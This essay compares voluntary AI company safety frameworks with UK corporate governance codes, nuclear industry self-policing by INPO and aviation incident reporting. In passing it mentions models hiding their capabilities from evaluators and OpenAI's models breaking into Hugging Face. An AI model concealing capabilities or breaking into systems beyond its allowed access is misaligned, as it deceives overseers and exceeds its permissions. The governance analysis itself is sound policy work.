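Suppose a two-month delay would cost a company $300 million and cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. The accident would do $100 billion of damage, so the delay is worth $500 million to the world. But the company has only $20 billion to lose, so the delay is worth just $100 million to the company, and it would make more money by going ahead. Thomas similarly argues that companies that expect a catastrophe to bankrupt them have little reason to worry about how much they would owe in lawsuits.

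The company in this example gets a fifth of the benefit of its own caution. That is far more than a fund manager gets from engagement, so AI companies may well do more voluntary safety work than investors did stewardship work. But a fifth is still too little when the stakes are this high.

Some of the damage from AI may also be permanent. The FRC could publish a code and try again after a decade of disappointing results. That delay is tolerable when the result is mediocre company boards. The danger of AI makes voluntary promises less adequate, but it also gives governments more reason to replace them with laws. Several governments have started doing this much sooner than any did with stewardship.

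### Companies that explain themselves

In one way, the British governance code for company boards is a closer match for AI safety commitments than the stewardship code is, because companies report on their own conduct under it. Researchers have also had longer to study it.

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, tracked 245 large non-financial companies from the end of 1998 to mid-2004 and checked their compliance with eight provisions, such as having different people as chairman and chief executive. Average compliance rose from about 77% to 91%. In one of the larger changes, the share of companies that limited executives' contracts to about a year, which made dismissing them cheaper, rose from 35% to 80%.

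Companies did much worse on the "explain" half of the code. The researchers counted an explanation as specific if it mentioned circumstances at the company that a reader could verify. This was a generous standard, because the explanation did not have to be a good business reason. In a hundred typical cases, companies complied in about ninety, said nothing in two, gave a general excuse in six and gave a specific reason in two. Reuters gave one of the general excuses in 1999, when it wrote that it had not named a senior independent director because it considered the appointment unnecessary at the time.

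Companies rarely improved their explanations. They tended to repeat the same weak one each year until they complied fully. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), the published version of the study, also reports rising compliance alongside standard excuses.

Shareholders seem to have ignored the explanations. Companies that complied or explained themselves properly returned about 5% a year more than those with poor explanations or none, and over 12% more after adjusting for company size and how cheap the shares were. Arcot and colleagues reason that if many investors had been reading the explanations, they would have bought shares in the first group and sold shares in the second until the gap shrank. The 12% is probably too high, because the adjustment leaves out shares' tendency to keep rising or falling for a while, which the researchers admit could matter.

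The pressure tended to come after a company's results worsened, as it did at the supermarket chain Morrison. Morrison failed to follow six of the eight provisions and gave poor explanations or none, but shareholders apparently didn't mind while the business did well. In July 2004, after buying a rival, it issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, and three more followed. It appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September.

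This is discouraging for AI frameworks. Morrison's shareholders had their own money at stake and still waited for a loss. Most people who use a chatbot have much less reason to read the developer's explanation for changing a threshold.

Cheffins and Reddy (2022), in *Thirty Years and Done*, complain about the opposite problem, too much compliance. The code for boards grew from 748 words in 1992 to nearly 6,300 in 2014, before the FRC cut it to about 4,200. A 2019 report found that 73% of the large companies it surveyed followed every provision. Cheffins and Reddy think that many did so because investors check compliance mechanically, and that companies adopted arrangements that didn't suit them. A contributor to the IoD paper who once ardently supported "comply or explain" has lost faith in it because a company that departs from any of the 41 provisions risks a dispute.

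AI companies haven't had this problem, again because they write their own rules. Investor pressure pushes a British board towards compliance because the board can't delete the provision about chairmen, whereas an AI company under pressure can change the provision. The finance record suggests that if the same twelve companies had to report against a common list written by someone else, they would follow the easily checked items and give poor explanations for not following the rest.

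Arcot and colleagues suggest that a regulator could make a provision compulsory with little loss where nearly everyone already complies and the rest can't say why they don't. All twelve AI frameworks include measures against misuse of a released model, so a basic duty to have such measures would be a natural candidate. Flexibility is more valuable where companies give varied and specific reasons for not following a provision.

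Cheffins and Reddy also offer the best argument against relying on a report's readers to protect outsiders. Shareholders receive the company's report, elect the directors and vote on pay. They have a motive to enforce provisions that protect their investment, but not necessarily ones that protect employees or the public, especially when those cost money. Cheffins and Reddy add that a code lets politicians avoid hard decisions. Theresa May had promised to put workers on company boards. Her government invited the FRC to add a code provision instead of passing a law. Companies could appoint a worker director, choose one of two weaker options, or explain why they had done none of these.

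The paper proposes abolishing the code and requiring companies to disclose a shorter list of facts about their boards. It expects good habits to survive, since companies on London's junior market had independent directors and audit committees without having to follow the code. Similarly, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before companies promised them in Seoul. But companies that didn't have to follow the code may have copied their habits from it, so it is hard to know how many of those habits would have formed without it.

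### Why nuclear plants police each other

Voluntary safety work has a much better record in some other industries. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, where industry bodies have been important in making operations safer. They think similar bodies could use AI companies' expertise, and they make five recommendations to those bodies and two to national regulators.

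The best-known example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant. Three decades later, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked.

Every two years, about 20 people inspected each nuclear site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from the industry, and the others came from rival utilities for that visit only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two more on site, where they also watched staff handle simulated emergencies. INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the heads of all 26 utilities in a private room and revealed every grade. Anyone whose plant got a 4 had to explain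 it at the meeting.

"Comply or explain" works only if someone reads the reports, can tell good ones from bad, and can act on them. INPO met these conditions without publishing its grades. The people who heard the grades listened because an accident at any plant could ruin them all. The inspectors could judge the work because many of them did the same job elsewhere. The industry's mutual insurer charged less for well-graded plants and would probably have dropped a utility that left INPO. If INPO found serious problems at a plant, it told the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

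At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, inspectors reported problems from 1984 on, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut. A panel that INPO had convened then condemned the owner's proposed recovery plan. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The oil spill commission thought this was when the industry learned that INPO had real power.

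World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures from James Ellis, then INPO's president. A typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and 91% by 2010. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six. Ellis had an interest in crediting INPO, and by then the plants also had a stricter regulator and better equipment. But the improvement is much larger than any that researchers have found for stewardship codes.

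INPO's history also casts some doubt on the idea that strict gates lead to pressure for weaker ones. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years. Senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority. Unlike Britain's asset managers, these executives had just seen how one careless member could harm the rest.

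### Why AI can't simply copy this

In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015), the former head of INPO, lists reasons why other industries have struggled to copy INPO. Utilities served separate regions, competed little, and had all been through the same disaster. They also used almost identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect, so an engineer from one utility could walk round another's plant.

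AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods so closely that Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence. They have had alarming incidents, but none threatened to close the whole industry. Other companies kept selling their models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

Financial incentives also helped INPO. An INPO executive quoted in Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Better-run plants shut down less often and sold more electricity. An AI company can gain from reliable products too, but a longer test for bioweapons risk mostly delays its revenue.

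Insurers may not be able to fill the gap. Thomas writes that the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single airliner, and that the government has to back them. Insurers also failed for decades to make companies' computer systems more secure, and their successes came mostly from requiring well-known basics such as prompt software updates. They might similarly get AI companies to secure model weights properly, but would find it harder to judge whether a model was hiding its capabilities.

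INPO has 300 staff and about 60 more people on loan, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), while METR has six people at Anthropic. INPO also pays industry salaries, which the oil spill commission thought essential because inspectors need to know at least as much as the people they inspect.

The same commission warned against giving the job to the oil industry's main lobby group, because nobody would trust it. INPO may not campaign for nuclear power. This is a problem for Thomas's plan to turn the Frontier Model Forum into a regulator. The Forum is a safety association, not just a lobby, but it also argues publicly about how far the law should go, and it would probably have to stop doing so under this plan.

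Most importantly, INPO has always had a regulator behind it. Two American schemes show what can happen without one. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market, and called the programme fundamentally flawed. Also in 2008, a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash and water. Power companies had been managing this waste under their own voluntary plan, and the federal environmental regulator had stepped back from regulating it.

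### Reporting mistakes in aviation

Aviation mainly offers a way to learn about small failures before they become accidents. Wildeford notes that early airlines voluntarily adopted safety practices through their associations, and that these practices later became the basis for formal rules. Since the 1990s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also encouraged pilots, mechanics and others to report their own mistakes without fear of punishment.

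In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway by mistake and reported it. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) explains that water had got into an electrical box and put out the runway lights, so the crew saw only the taxiway lights. A pilot who expected to lose their licence might have said as little as possible, but this crew talked freely, so the airport could fix the problem before another crew made the same mistake.

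The FAA says the risk of death on commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and it credits the industry's shared safety work along with new aircraft, regulations and other measures. But the FAA is assessing its own programme, and the figure doesn't show how much the voluntary part achieved.

The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that voluntary channels are usually better for reporting minor AI incidents and early warnings, and that overly broad legal duties could discourage companies from sharing them. This is plausible, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, discusses voluntary channels alongside mandatory reporting. But the FAA can ground an airline that is reckless or refuses to cooperate, and its promise not to punish honest mistakes is valuable because the agency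 could otherwise punish them. An AI company that faces a maximum fine of $1 million has much less to gain from an amnesty.

Newcomers are now testing the nuclear model as well. INPO membership is voluntary, and every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, but new companies are hesitating to join. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join this year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Most of the new developers have never built a reactor, so they don't yet have expensive shutdowns to avoid. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, which its chairman justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture.
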